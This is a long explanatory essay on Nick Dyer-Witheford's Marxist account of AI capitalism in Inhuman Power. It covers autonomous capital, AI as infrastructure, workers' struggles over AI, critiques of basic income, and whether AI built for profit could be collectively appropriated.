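# Nick Dyer-Witheford on communist AI and anti-capitalist AI politics

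## What Inhuman Power says about AI and capitalism

Anti-capitalist politics of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from ownership. A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and they build them for profit. Marxist writers ask what this means for people who live by wages, and whether the same technology could serve a society without profit. Nick Dyer-Witheford, who teaches information and media studies at the University of Western Ontario in Canada, has written about computing from this standpoint since *Cyber-Marx* (1999). He wrote his book on AI, *Inhuman Power* (2019), with Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, a colleague at the same university who studies logistics and retailing, and James Steinhoff, who was then writing a dissertation there on work in the AI industry. Its three chapters cover AI as infrastructure, employment and class conflict, and machines with general intelligence.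 The conclusion is called "Communist AI", their name for AI that people own collectively and that no longer serves the drive for profit. Its proposals depend on the book's analysis of capitalism, which begins with Marx on machinery.

### Why firms replace workers with machines

Marx used "capital" to mean wealth that its owners invest to produce more wealth by employing wage labour, and also the social system that rests on this. Competition pushes firms to adopt machines, even if none of them wants fewer workers for its own sake. Suppose every shirt-maker in a country needs an hour of labour per shirt, and shirts sell at a price that reflects that hour (leaving the cloth aside). One firm installs a machine with which a worker makes two shirts an hour. Until the market price falls, this firm earns from one hour's wages what its rivals earn from two. It can also cut its price a little and take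 their customers. The rivals have to buy the machine or close. Once they all own it, the price falls towards half an hour's labour plus wear on the machine, the extra profit disappears, and a firm that wants it back has to install another machine.

Marx drew two longer-run consequences. First, when the goods workers live on take less labour to make, less of the working day covers their wages and more goes to the employer. He called this gain relative surplus value. Second, spending on machinery and materials (constant capital, *c*) grows relative to spending on wages (variable capital, *v*). In Marx's theory, machines only pass on what they cost, and living labour alone adds new value. Surplus value (*s*) therefore comes only from the labour that wages buy, while the rate of profit, *s*/(*c* + *v*), is measured against all spending. If *s* equals *v*, the rate of profit is 50 per cent in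 an economy that spends as much on machines as on wages, and 20 per cent in one that spends four times as much on machines. Each owner gains by cutting labour, but when all owners do so, they shrink the source of their profit. They can offset this for a time by producing more or by getting more surplus out of each worker.

Workers displaced by machines may become what Marx called a surplus population, people whom capital no longer needs as workers. Marxists have long disagreed about whether many will. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a long online summary of the book, presents a counterargument from the Marxist theorist George Caffentzis that more machinery per worker in one sector goes with less in another, and that service jobs have multiplied since the 1980s.

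This kind of theory also has a limit. In his paper *Vectors for Workers* (2026), Matteo Pasquinelli separates theories of automation that explain machines by their economic function from those that look at how the division of labour shaped their design, and he remarks that the first kind is usually agnostic about design. Competition can explain why a firm buys an AI system, but it does not show that the system is fit only for making profit. A case for or against communist AI needs some view on whether it is.

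### AI as the power of autonomous capital

The book's title comes from Marx, who wrote in 1844 that "an inhuman power rules over everything". He was describing workers who had lost control over what they made, how they made it and their relations with other people. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues argue that this process culminates in AI, the point at which the market system "assumes a life of its own". They call it the power of autonomous capital.

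The phrase sounds mystical, but it has a fairly plain reading. A nineteenth-century mill needed hands to tend the machines, overseers to watch the hands, and clerks and salesmen to move the goods. All of these people could bargain, slow down or walk out. AI extends automation to the perceiving and judging parts of such jobs, and to selling, lending and supervision as well as manufacture. Capital becomes more autonomous as investment, production and sale go on with fewer people whose refusal could stop them. None of this requires a machine with wishes of its own. Dyer-Witheford put the danger briefly in an August 2019 interview, DigiLabour's *Dyer-Witheford: AI Capitalism*: people who hope that AI will free humans from capital should remember that it may do the reverse, so that "capital becomes free from the human". (He stressed there that he was giving a personal reading of a collaborative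 book.)

The authors did not think capitalism had got that far. AI-capitalism is their name for a capitalism organised around AI, and they call its present phase "actually-existing AI-capitalism", after the left's old phrase for the Soviet bloc, "actually-existing socialism". They mean a period of experimental and uneven adoption, which might last much longer than enthusiasts expect. In *A Spectre Haunts the Planet*, the preface to a later book on the big technology companies, Dyer-Witheford and Alessandra Mularoni (2025) still warn of a digital capitalism that grows independent of humans and in the end threatens their existence. They reject the conclusion of Nick Land, a reactionary philosopher who foresees the same outcome and celebrates it.

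### Means of cognition

Most AI systems in 2019 did one narrow task each, but the first chapter of *Inhuman Power* argues that AI could become infrastructure for the whole economy. It draws on Marx's concept of the "general conditions of production", the technologies, institutions and practices that form the environment for production in a given place and time. Roads, canals and railways are the usual examples. Marx wrote about means of communication and transport, and *Inhuman Power* adds "means of cognition", AI that supplies perception and reasoning as the grid supplies electricity. The comparison with electricity came from the AI industry. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, was calling AI "the new electricity" in 2016.

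Unlike a tool, which belongs to one firm and may give it an edge, infrastructure is something every firm takes for granted. Its owners can still charge for it. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that the railway tycoons made their millions by building one of the general conditions of their century, and that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and their Chinese counterparts want to sell AI capacities, mostly through the cloud, that other businesses cannot operate without day to day. According to the book, these companies benefit from heavy government subsidies for AI, given for economic and military reasons. They also benefit because much AI software is open source, free for anyone to use and improve, and volunteers' work on it tends to end up on the same few companies' platforms.

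The authors expect means of cognition to give capital an "unprecedented independence from labour". Earlier infrastructure moved goods, messages and power, but left perception and reasoning to people. If firms can buy perception and reasoning as a utility too, they lose one of their main reasons for needing workers in any particular place or trade. The authors grant that AI currently needs people to produce, clean and label its data, but they regard this as a stage. Mario Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020) quotes their remark that data scientists and data cleaners alike "may both be working themselves out of a job".

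Here *Inhuman Power* breaks with a school to which Dyer-Witheford himself had contributed. Post-operaismo, which grew out of the Italian workerist Marxism of the 1960s, took Marx's phrase "general intellect" to mean the shared knowledge of networked workers. Its theorists hoped that if production runs on what people know and say to each other, they might one day run it without bosses. *Inhuman Power* returns to what its authors consider Marx's own sense, in which the general intellect is social knowledge that capital has absorbed into its machines. Dyer-Witheford called this "auto-critique" and attributed the change to the rise since the 1990s of giant platforms that gather everyone's data.

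The analogy with electricity supports this argument less than it seems to, because employers kept hiring as electrification transformed nearly every industry. The argument also needs the premise that AI can replace what workers contribute, across most jobs and at a lower price. The evidence for that was thin in 2019, as Inhuman Power acknowledges. It cites a 2017 survey of people at an AI conference, which found low adoption outside the largest technology companies, and gives market estimates that cannot be reconciled. One puts the industry's revenue at $126 billion in 2015, and another puts world spending on AI at $19.1 billion in 2018. On jobs, Dyer-Witheford spoke of a possible "slow tsunami", with more insecure work, a widening gap between a well-paid technical elite and everyone else, and perhaps eventually a general crisis of employment. The second chapter traces these pressures through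 workplaces and daily life, and lists seven kinds of conflict they cause.

### Machines that work for a living

The third chapter is openly speculative. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could apply what it learned in one domain to another. Marx held that only humans perform labour, because they imagine, plan and adapt where animals and machines do not. The chapter argues that research on animals has weakened this contrast, and that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, weakened it further with moves that observers would have called creative in a human player. As *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* reconstructs the argument, an AGI would also have to occupy a worker's social position to create value. It would have to buy the electricity and computing power it needed, and have nothing to sell except its capacity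 to work. It would then change from constant capital, equipment that transfers its cost to the product, to variable capital, labour that adds new value. Ozancan Bozkurt's review, *Inhuman Power* (2023), describes this as the machine's own proletarianisation. Profit could then continue without any human workers, and the whole species would be a surplus population, which the chapter, as quoted by Khreiche, calls "outdated hardware".

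Other Marxists reject the claim about value outright. In *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (Cosmonaut magazine, 2021), Ian Wright argues that only humans can change the general level of profit, because they have causal powers of invention and adaptation that machines lack. Wright regards the contrary view as reactionary because it serves the claims of capital. *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Cosmonaut, 2023) criticises this defence for assuming that Marx's theory needs a fundamental difference between people and machines. Unlike Marx's account of competition, Wright's version is vulnerable to progress in AI, because each new thing that machines learn to do shortens the list of uniquely human powers.

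Whether only humans create value matters a good deal for the far future. If they do, a fully automated capitalism would destroy its own profits, and capital can never quite dispense with people. If *Inhuman Power* is right, it can. The dispute matters less for the nearer future than its intensity suggests, because the firm in the shirt example lays off workers when the machine is cheaper, whichever theory of value is correct.

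### Minimisers and maximisers

In the authors' view, most of the left had failed to take any of this seriously, for two opposite reasons. One group minimises AI. Their example is the writer and film-maker Astra Taylor, who coined "fauxtomation" in *The Automation Charade* (2018) for systems that pass as automatic while people do the work out of sight. Taylor argues that the public gives automation too much credit and so fails to see, or to value, the labour behind it; one of the essay's cases is a documentary about the moderators who screen content for online platforms. e-flux's *The Rise of the Robots Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* summarises the essay's political point, that there is little evidence that robots will soon take most jobs, and that capitalists and technologists have worked hard to make people believe otherwise. By Khreiche's account, the authors accept much of this, including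 that employers use the threat of automation to intimidate workers. They object that it underrates what the technology can do and where it is heading. Dyer-Witheford conceded to DigiLabour that the sceptics' view held "a large part of truth" for the moment.

The maximisers are the left accelerationists, who think that people can take over advanced capitalist technology and build a post-capitalist society in which people work little. Khreiche lists the books that *Inhuman Power* responds to: *Inventing the Future* by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, Paul Mason's *Postcapitalism*, and Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*. These writers can quote Marx's most hopeful passages about growing powers of production, but Dyer-Witheford objects that they leave out his darker passages on machinery as domination. He thought that combining capitalist-owned AI with a universal basic income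 would leave people with no power over the owners and still dependent on buying everything they need. Srnicek endorsed *Inhuman Power* despite its criticism, and the publisher's page quotes him calling it "fascinating and pioneering".

Bozkurt gives the best explanation of why Inhuman Power does not settle on the view that AI is somewhat overhyped and somewhat promising: the authors attack a premise that minimisers and maximisers share, that social change follows directly from technical development. Minimisers think weak technology means that little will change, and maximisers think strong technology opens the way out of capitalism. An intermediate estimate of the technology would rest on the same premise. The authors argue that the same machine can oppress or emancipate, depending on class struggle and on competition between firms, so a better forecast of AI's abilities would not tell anyone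 what politics to adopt. They also think such a forecast cannot be made. In a line that Khreiche quotes, they write that AI's possible futures "can, and should, instil political vertigo".

The point about the shared premise is good but somewhat unfair to Taylor, whose essay is largely about who gains from the belief in automation. The vertigo is harder to use, because it comes with no probabilities and almost any course of events would fit it. It is also hard to reconcile with the publisher's summary, which claims that AI on its current path will make humanity obsolete or turn it into a species of wage-earning transhumans, and that only communist revolution can prevent this. The introduction is far more guarded and allows that AI-capitalism may "stagnate, stall out and implode".

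In their 2025 book *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni still allow that generative AI, which produces text and images, may "simply not work out". Chatbots invented answers, and models might degenerate if developers trained them only on the output of other models. Either problem could burst a financial bubble. Technology shares had already dropped sharply in August 2024 on fears of hype.

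As of late 2026, a technical stall looks unlikely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the evaluation group METR. They found rapid gains in the abilities that matter for AI research and development, and growing difficulty in measuring them. Investors may still have overpaid, but the minimisers now have to base their case on how firms use AI and on the human work behind it, and much less on what the systems cannot do.

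## How workers and users contest AI under capitalism

The second chapter of *Inhuman Power* discusses the debate over whether AI will destroy most jobs. Some forecasters, many of them computer scientists, expect mass unemployment, while mainstream economists mostly expect new jobs to replace the old ones. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, Dyer-Witheford and colleagues regard unemployment as an outcome of conflict between employers and workers, rather than simply picking a side. Their approach comes from autonomist Marxism, which shares post-operaismo's roots in Italian workerism and treats workers' resistance as one of the things that change capitalism.

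### Class composition

The central idea of this current is class composition, which Woodcock (2026) explains in *Why Class Composition?*. Technical composition is how an employer organises work, including the tools, tasks, supervision and pay. Political composition is how workers organise themselves, through unions, strikes and other tactics. Woodcock and the other editors of *Notes from Below* added a third term, social composition, for life outside work. They did so after studying Deliveroo's food couriers and finding that ties within migrant communities, as well as the delivery app, shaped how the couriers organised.

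Autonomists see a cycle in this. Workers find the weak points in production and organise around them (recomposition), then employers reorganise production to remove those weak points and break up the workers' power (decomposition). Skilled craftsmen could hold up production in an early factory because nobody else knew the work. The assembly line broke that work into simple tasks, but it gathered thousands of people in one plant, where a stoppage in one section could halt the rest, and these workers built mass unions. From the 1970s employers automated factories and offices, moved production to countries with lower wages and shifted money into finance. In *Cybernetics and the Making of a Global Proletariat*, Dyer-Witheford argues that computers helped break up the industrial working class of the rich countries in this way, and that they also laid the technical basis for a new, worldwide working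 class.

Woodcock calls the step from working conditions to organisation a "leap" that is neither mechanical nor predictable. Dyer-Witheford had his own doubts about the autonomist tradition, which he called "chronically optimistic" in *Cyber-Proletariat*, a 2015 interview with Gavin Mueller.

In a review of the Spanish translation, *Poder inhumano*, Ramírez Chaves (2026) interprets AI as capital's response to workers' attempts at recomposition, especially since the 2008 financial crisis. This claim is hard to test because competition would push firms to buy AI even if their workers had never gone on strike, and a firm that fears both its rivals and its workers would buy the same system. The weaker claim that AI can break up workers' organisation, whatever the buyer's motive, is easier to defend.

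Autonomists also expect conflict outside the workplace. Their term "social factory" covers the whole circuit on which profit depends, including schools, households and shops, and they think conflict can arise anywhere in it. The chapter's list of conflicts over AI therefore includes many that don't involve strikes.

### The heptagon of struggles

*Inhuman Power* calls its list of seven struggles the heptagon of struggles. The acknowledgements credit much of it to "Log Out!", a conference on workers' resistance in the platform economy at the University of Toronto in March 2018. Dyer-Witheford described all seven for DigiLabour.

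The first is the struggle of workers whom software already manages by assigning their tasks, timing them and rating them. Dyer-Witheford's examples are Amazon warehouse staff, food couriers, on-demand drivers, and the online "click-workers" who clean data and moderate content. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* adds that robots cut Amazon's order-processing time by a fifth while the pressure on its workers grew. Such workers can win better pay, limits on monitoring, or legal status as employees. In *Left Populism and Platform Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford describes a French proposal to presume that anyone who depends economically on a platform is its employee. He also calls AB 5, a 2019 California law on employee status, an important step. But in November 2020, California voters passed a ballot measure, financed by Uber, Lyft and other companies, that exempted app-based drivers from the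 law. Employee status would still have left the companies in control of the software.

Employees of technology companies have protested against their employers' work for the US military, immigration authorities and border police. Thousands at Google objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract. Google also published a pledge not to build AI for weapons, but employees gained no say over later projects, and the company dropped the pledge in February 2025.

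The movement against surveillance has grown since Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US intelligence agencies, and now confronts facial recognition. It can win laws, such as San Francisco's 2019 ban on the use of facial recognition by city departments. Such bans restrict some users, but companies continue to develop the technology and collect images. The movement's political allies are also unreliable. Dyer-Witheford notes that anti-surveillance activists have criticised left parties for going along with state monitoring of terrorist or separatist threats.

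Conflict over social media's effects reached a crisis with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. Some people left the platforms in disgust, which Dyer-Witheford calls "network defection". He thinks the scandal raises a larger question about the advertising techniques that drive the whole system. Leaving one network doesn't change those techniques, and it makes it harder to reach friends or customers who stay.

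A fifth group of campaigners challenges racial and gender discrimination by AI systems in hiring, policing and welfare. They can get an agency to withdraw a system or a developer to correct it. Correcting a system matters a good deal to the people it harmed. But a hiring system that treats men and women equally still serves an employer who wants to hire as few people as possible.

City residents have fought plans to give large AI firms control of the data from sensor-filled streets and buildings. Dyer-Witheford's example in the left populism paper is Quayside, a project on Toronto's waterfront by a sister company of Google. The company abandoned it in May 2020 after long local opposition, though it blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Under its left-wing mayor Ada Colau, Barcelona tried treating data from services such as transport as a public asset for use in planning. Left parties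 then suffered setbacks in municipal elections there and in Madrid, and a policy like Barcelona's can end when the city government behind it loses power.

The last struggle is the general "techlash" against the largest firms, which has revived interest in regulation, antitrust law and other forms of ownership. Of these, only the demand for different ownership bears on who controls AI in the long run. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed barring companies with global revenue above $25 billion from both running a platform and selling their own products on it. Dyer-Witheford points out that antitrust is "not inherently anti-capitalist", since it protects markets from their tendency towards monopoly. Rupert Murdoch, whose media companies compete with the platforms for advertising, supported breaking them up. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni add in *Framing Big Tech* (2022) that news coverage of antitrust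 tends to push aside more radical proposals, such as those of the Black Lives Matter movement.

### Whether the seven can combine

Dyer-Witheford called AI an "invisible attractor" around which these movements' separate disputes were forming. He did not claim that the movements shared a programme, and he told DigiLabour that none of them necessarily made opposition to corporate AI its central demand. He thought an employment crisis might intensify the disputes.

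An attractor is much looser than an alliance. *Nick Srnicek's Model of Platform Capitalism*, a later text on the P2P Foundation Wiki credited to Dyer-Witheford, says that the heptagon "overestimates the political consistency" of the revolt. Hostility to state surveillance, toxic social media and monopolies also has right-wing versions, some of them neofascist. The same text suggests adding environmental protest to the list, and gives the 2019 walkouts by Amazon employees as an example.

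Pay also divides the people who make AI. *Inhuman Power* cites a newspaper estimate that typical specialists could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares, in an industry that also relies on poorly paid data cleaners. The book sees a common interest between the two groups because both may be automating their own jobs. Steinhoff (2019), in *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, partly supports this view. He concludes from interviews with workers and managers in the industry that even this highly skilled work remains under capital's control, and that theorists who saw it as newly independent had mistaken "obsolescence for autonomy". But a shared risk some years away is a weak basis for solidarity when the specialists can save for it and the data cleaners cannot.

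Such alliances formed in some of the protests of 2011 but not in others. Dyer-Witheford told Mueller that the occupation of Tahrir Square in Cairo united very different classes against a corrupt regime. In Britain, students rebelled on campuses and the poorest rioted in the cities, both against austerity, but the two groups hardly met and often distrusted each other. He wanted new kinds of labour organisation that could include precarious workers and unemployed people, and was encouraged by coalitions in Ontario between unions and veterans of the Occupy movement. In a later interview with Timo Daum, he called "the building of class unity across segmentation and stratification" the real issue. The heptagon shows the different segments but gives little guidance on how to unite them.

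### Conflict over generative AI

In *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni report that workers are responding to generative AI with strikes and lawsuits. They expect pickets, occupations, marches, blockades and riots to be at the core of resistance, because movements defending human workers are committed from the outset to physical presence, "bodies on the line".

They also expect these movements to use AI themselves. They foresee an "automation of the common" on the platforms that already support rioters, organise workers and arrange mutual aid. "The common" is the autonomist term for what people produce and share outside the market. The movements would need access to the technology, and they think competition between companies may have made generative AI designs openly available. If so, protesters could use these designs for their own ends, as they once did with social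 media.

However, anyone can use open designs. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni warn that fascist movements are "well positioned" to deploy generative AI, with terrifying consequences, and that movements of both left and right will face stronger AI from military and security forces, with the left attacked more heavily. This is hard to reconcile with their hopes for the common. If opponents and the state have the same tools and more computing power, AI gives a movement no advantage over them and may only keep it from falling further behind. Their emphasis on physical protest looks like the more robust part of the argument.

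### Three recent disputes

The authors did not sort the following cases into their seven categories, and the match is an outside interpretation.

SAG-AFTRA, the US union of screen and voice performers, struck against major video game companies from July 2024 to June 2025, chiefly over AI. Performers feared that companies would copy their voices and movements and then stop hiring them. In July 2025, 95 per cent of those voting approved a contract that raised pay by about 15 per cent immediately and required companies to disclose their use of digital replicas and obtain the performer's consent. Performers may also suspend that consent during a strike, so a company cannot use a striker's replica to produce new material. This workplace struggle ended in a substantial win, but the win rests on the performer's right to a particular voice or body. A clerk or programmer whose work a general model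 can do has nothing comparable to withhold.

Data workers are in a weaker position. The Data Workers' Inquiry enlists people who label and check AI data in 13 countries to research their own working conditions. Sachenbacher's *Data Workers' Inquiry* reports that they found wage theft, deliberate hiring from vulnerable groups, non-disclosure agreements, sexual violence, psychological trauma, and no noteworthy help from established unions. Sachenbacher, who belongs to the core research team, credits the project with direct and lasting improvements for workers. The project fits the first category too, but so far it has mainly produced knowledge, which workers need before they can bargain but which is no substitute for bargaining.

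The third dispute does not fit the heptagon well. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre linked to Amazon, after residents objected to its demand for water and electricity. The developer went on with a redesigned project outside the city limits. In 2019 "conflict over the digital city" meant conflict over control of urban data, but these residents were fighting over the physical resources that AI consumes. Their campaign is closer to the environmental protest that Dyer-Witheford added later.

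### If capital needs fewer workers

The book's own argument poses a problem for all of these struggles. Strikes work by stopping production, so they lose their force if AI makes capital independent of labour, as the authors fear.

AI can weaken workers' bargaining power well before anyone is dismissed. Suppose a full strike at a call centre once stopped all 10,000 of its daily calls. If the company now has chatbots that can handle 8,000, the same strike stops only 2,000, and the company still saves the strikers' wages. The workers have lost most of their bargaining power while employment has not changed, so job statistics may not show the effect that matters most here.

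The heptagon contains a partial answer. Five of its seven struggles do not depend on withholding labour, because people whom capital does not need as workers still live in cities, vote, and deal with police and welfare offices. Blockades and occupations, which the 2025 book emphasises, can also stop a business from outside. But these methods mostly work through governments or provoke them, and the authors expect governments to have the better machines. Beyond such resistance, the authors' answer is collective ownership of AI.

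Woodcock's account suggests another reply. Expensive equipment may push some workers out of a workplace but give those who remain more power, because the owner loses more money for every hour it stands idle. The technicians and electricians who keep data centres running might be in this position. But there would be few of them, and their interests might not match those of the people the data centres replace.

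Sachenbacher argues that AI still needs people. Data work is indispensable to building and supervising it, and generative AI mostly replaces routine tasks such as writing emails, while creating new work in checking its output. This is a serious objection to the book's forecast, although AI systems have become much more capable since most of the evidence behind it appeared. It is less reassuring for workers. The data workers in the inquiry are indispensable as a group but have little power, because companies can set those in one country against those in another. Capital can weaken workers by making them replaceable by other people, without fully automating their jobs.

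The early evidence on employment is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used US payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Both studies cover systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so neither can rule out a larger effect now. If the American pattern holds, employers are cutting recruitment before they dismiss experienced staff. That would fit the "slow tsunami" better than a sudden collapse. It would also be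 a problem for unions, which organise people who already have jobs, and would give workers a reason to bargain over AI early, as the game performers did, while employers still need them.

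## Whether AI built for profit can be taken over and changed

Even when a union wins a good contract on AI, the employer still decides what the AI is for. The conclusion of *Inhuman Power* therefore proposes expropriation, which means taking productive property from its private owners and placing it under collective ownership. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, Dyer-Witheford and colleagues want the new owners to apply AI in other sectors too, and to run the infrastructure that contains it for general use. People would work substantially shorter hours, but they would still work, as members of a free association, so this differs considerably from the fully automated society of the left accelerationists.

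Bozkurt also reports a demand that workers and subordinated groups take part in making and regulating AI. Without their participation, collective ownership could mean that a ministry runs the same data centres with the same managers. Including groups other than workers matters too, because a welfare claimant may have more at stake in an AI system than anyone who works on it.

### Why a basic income falls short

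A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, may be an easier way to share the gains from AI, but it would leave AI companies to decide which systems to build, which jobs to remove and what to charge. If a government funded the income by taxing these companies, they could threaten to invest elsewhere, and the government might then cut the tax. People who no longer worked for the companies could not strike in protest.

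A basic income would also leave competitive pressures in place. Khreiche quotes the book's claim that only capitalism has "a systematic imperative to recruit labor, replace it with machines" and speed up markets. By his account, the authors think a basic income would not be enough even if combined with high-tech environmental planning. Dyer-Witheford had made a more tactical objection in the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Marx, Capitalism, and Technology*, an interview with Daum. He said that if capital faced another surge of uprisings like those of 2011, it could pacify people with a basic income that only slightly eased the insecurity of wage work.

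One reply, from Srnicek and Williams's *Inventing the Future*, is that a sufficiently high basic income would strengthen workers, who could refuse bad jobs and hold out longer on strike. This seems right as long as employers need workers, and it makes basic income a better near-term reform than *Inhuman Power* allows. But it fails in the future that *Inhuman Power* warns of, where employers lose nothing when someone refuses a job.

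### Toscano and Bernes on logistics

Expropriating AI systems poses a problem if they are unfit for any purpose but profit. The book approaches this problem through a dispute about logistics, the management of how goods move between factories, warehouses and shops. The dispute is about whether people can reconfigure technology built for capital to serve different social purposes.

Alberto Toscano, a social theorist, opened the dispute in about 2011 with *Logistics and Opposition*, an article for Mute magazine. He criticised the Invisible Committee, an anonymous French group that recommended sabotaging rail lines and power networks, and asked whether radicals should instead imagine putting such networks to new uses. Jasper Bernes (2013) answered with *Logistics, Counterlogistics and the Communist Prospect* in the communist journal *Endnotes*. He drew on the experience of November 2011, when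 about 20,000 people blockaded the port of Oakland, California.

Bernes argues that logistics differs from most machinery because its main use is to find cheap labour. Suppose the wages for sewing a shirt come to $8 in one country and $1 in another, and shipping costs 50 cents. Moving the work to the second country saves the firm $6.50 without saving any labour. If wages were equal, shipping the shirt would only waste fuel. Workers who took over such a system would therefore control something "constitutively hostile to them and their needs", and much of it would have no purpose once they abolished wage differences.

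Bernes also thinks that nobody can take over only part of the system. Production of some goods is concentrated in a few countries, so the system "must be managed as a totality or not at all". A revolution would probably start in one region, which would then have to trade with capitalist countries and match their costs. He points to revolutionary Russia and Spain, where militants forced up output because they needed exports to pay for arms and other goods. Both countries eventually brought in piece rates and bonuses.

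According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, Bernes also objects to sorting technologies into bad ones, such as nuclear weapons, and good ones, such as antibiotics, because this treats each as a separate tool when it belongs to a complicated network. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, makes a similar point about an open letter in which AI researchers disowned AI weapons. It argues that such distinctions are hard to maintain because the lines between science and the military have long been blurred.

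Bernes's alternative is "delinking", a break with global supply chains in which people find other ways to meet their needs. They would begin with an inventory of what is around them: how to keep the water running, how to stop nuclear reactors melting down, what local workshops can make.

Toscano replied in *Lineaments of the Logistical State* (Viewpoint Magazine, 2014) that he had never meant that every capitalist system has a use after capitalism. Perhaps most do not, he wrote, and only a practical test could show which do. He welcomed the inventory, and both writers expect smaller ships. He also agreed that much of the present system is irrational, citing Sergio Bologna, a workerist theorist who worked as a logistics consultant and said that most containers going east from Europe carry waste or nothing.

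Bernes and Toscano disagree about delinking. Bernes says people will need other ways of meeting their needs, and Toscano answers that in many cases "they won't" find any. Toscano also denies that logistics is more hostile to workers than the factory was. The assembly line once looked like the end of workers' bargaining power too, and some Chinese workers have gained wages and power from the global system that weakened dockers in California.

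Toscano expects any complex society to retain what he calls "necessary alienation", including some unequal authority and some processes most people do not understand. He thinks this is tolerable if control is collective. Bernes finds the phrase "necessary alienation" ominous.

Bernes has the better case on the machinery of long-distance trade, because his wage argument explains why so much of it exists. Toscano is more convincing about the first winter after a revolution, when a city of several million people would still need food. Neither has an example of a large system that workers converted and then ran. Toscano mentions the Lucas Plan of 1976, in which staff at the British arms and aerospace manufacturer Lucas Aerospace proposed about 150 other products, including kidney machines. Management rejected the plan. In Florence, workers occupied the GKN car-axle factory after its owner announced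 its closure in July 2021, and drafted a plan to convert it to sustainable public transport. These plans show that skilled workers can redesign production in a plant they know well, but an AI system is harder to know in that way.

### A warehouse system as a test

Warehouse management software is a good test of both arguments, though neither writer examines it in detail. It records where every item is, forecasts orders, assigns each worker the next task and times how long it takes.

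The stock record is the easiest part to keep, since any society that stores medicines has to know where they are. The new owners could scrap the function that flags slow workers for dismissal, but they would have to rebuild the part that assigns tasks. Suppose a warehouse ships 6,000 items a day, which takes 60 hours of labour if each worker handles 100 items an hour and 80 hours if each handles 75. A program set to minimise the wage bill picks the faster pace. A workers' assembly could make 75 the maximum, and the same program would plan the best routes within that limit. Toscano's approach works well here because the change to the code is small.

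Bernes's objections apply more to what the software has learned. It estimates how long a task should take from records of people who feared dismissal, so its estimates would still reflect the old discipline until the new owners collected new records. The forecasts have a worse problem because they rest on sales, which don't show that a family needs a heater if it cannot afford one. A collective that wanted to distribute goods by need would have to change both the data and the target, leaving little of the original model. The forecasts also presuppose suppliers on other continents. If those suppliers stopped trading with the new owners, goods could run out even if the software worked perfectly.

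Changing these systems would also require people who know how. Bernes cites the sociologist Richard Sennett's visit to an automated bakery, where workers chose loaves by touching icons on a screen. When the machines broke down, as they often did, nobody could bake by hand. Warehouse staff who follow a scanner would be in a similar position if they came to own the system, since only a few engineers could alter it. Toscano is right that collective control doesn't require everyone to understand everything, but other people would need some way of checking the engineers' work.

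Machine learning seems harder to reconfigure than shipping infrastructure in one respect, because a trained model depends on its earlier use, while a container is unaffected by what it carried. But retraining a model is much quicker than moving a port.

Bernes's point about scale applies most strongly to hardware. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and a single Dutch company supplies the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A government that seized the data centres on its territory and copied the models in them would still depend on companies beyond its reach for the next generation of chips. It could run the seized equipment for some years, but whether that would be enough depends on how far it needed to keep up with AI elsewhere.

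### Refusing AI and appropriating it

*Inhuman Power* does not fully side with either writer. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, it rejects both accelerationist hopes and spontaneous machine-breaking, and sees the possibility of communism in disrupting capital's drive to cut costs and speed up sales. It draws on Raniero Panzieri, a founder of workerism, who thought that employers' power over workers was built into machinery itself. Bernes writes in a footnote that, as a consequence, workers who seized and managed the factories might only be administering the same domination in another way. Abolishing capital would therefore include completely reorganising technology and infrastructure so that they no longer served productivity.

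This leads to the claim that there is no sharp line between refusing AI and appropriating it, and that the saboteur is closer to the defender of a system than people assume. In the warehouse, for example, a worker who disables the timing function but leaves the stock record running has sabotaged the employer's system and also taken a first step in converting it.

Panzieri's position conflicts somewhat with the promise of shorter hours. In the warehouse example, the humane pace takes a third more labour for the same output. A society that slows its machines and also shortens its working day has to produce less or save labour elsewhere. It could save some by cutting advertising, duplicate brands and needless transport, but the authors' case depends on how much labour these cuts would save.

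The position also leaves open how the expropriation would happen. Dyer-Witheford's co-authors, Steinhoff and Kjøsen (2021), complain in *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?*, an introduction to an issue of the journal *New Proposals*, that left accelerationism glosses over how capital is supposed to end. Judging by its reviews, the same complaint applies to "Communist AI". The reviewers report what should happen to AI capital, but mention no account of who would take it or how they would overcome the owners' resistance.

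Dyer-Witheford's own confidence has varied. He told Daum that he had been too optimistic about digital technology in 1999 and perhaps too pessimistic in 2015, and joked that he had now reached perfectly balanced realism. Around the end of 2022, he discussed degrowth, the planned reduction of material consumption in rich economies, with Bue Rübner Hansen and Emanuele Leonardi. He told them that autonomist Marxists had divided between enthusiasm for technology and relentless criticism of it, and that he had "tended to the former position". He attributed his change of view to the climate and biodiversity crises, the work on *Inhuman Power*, and ecological Marxists such as Rübner Hansen and Leonardi.

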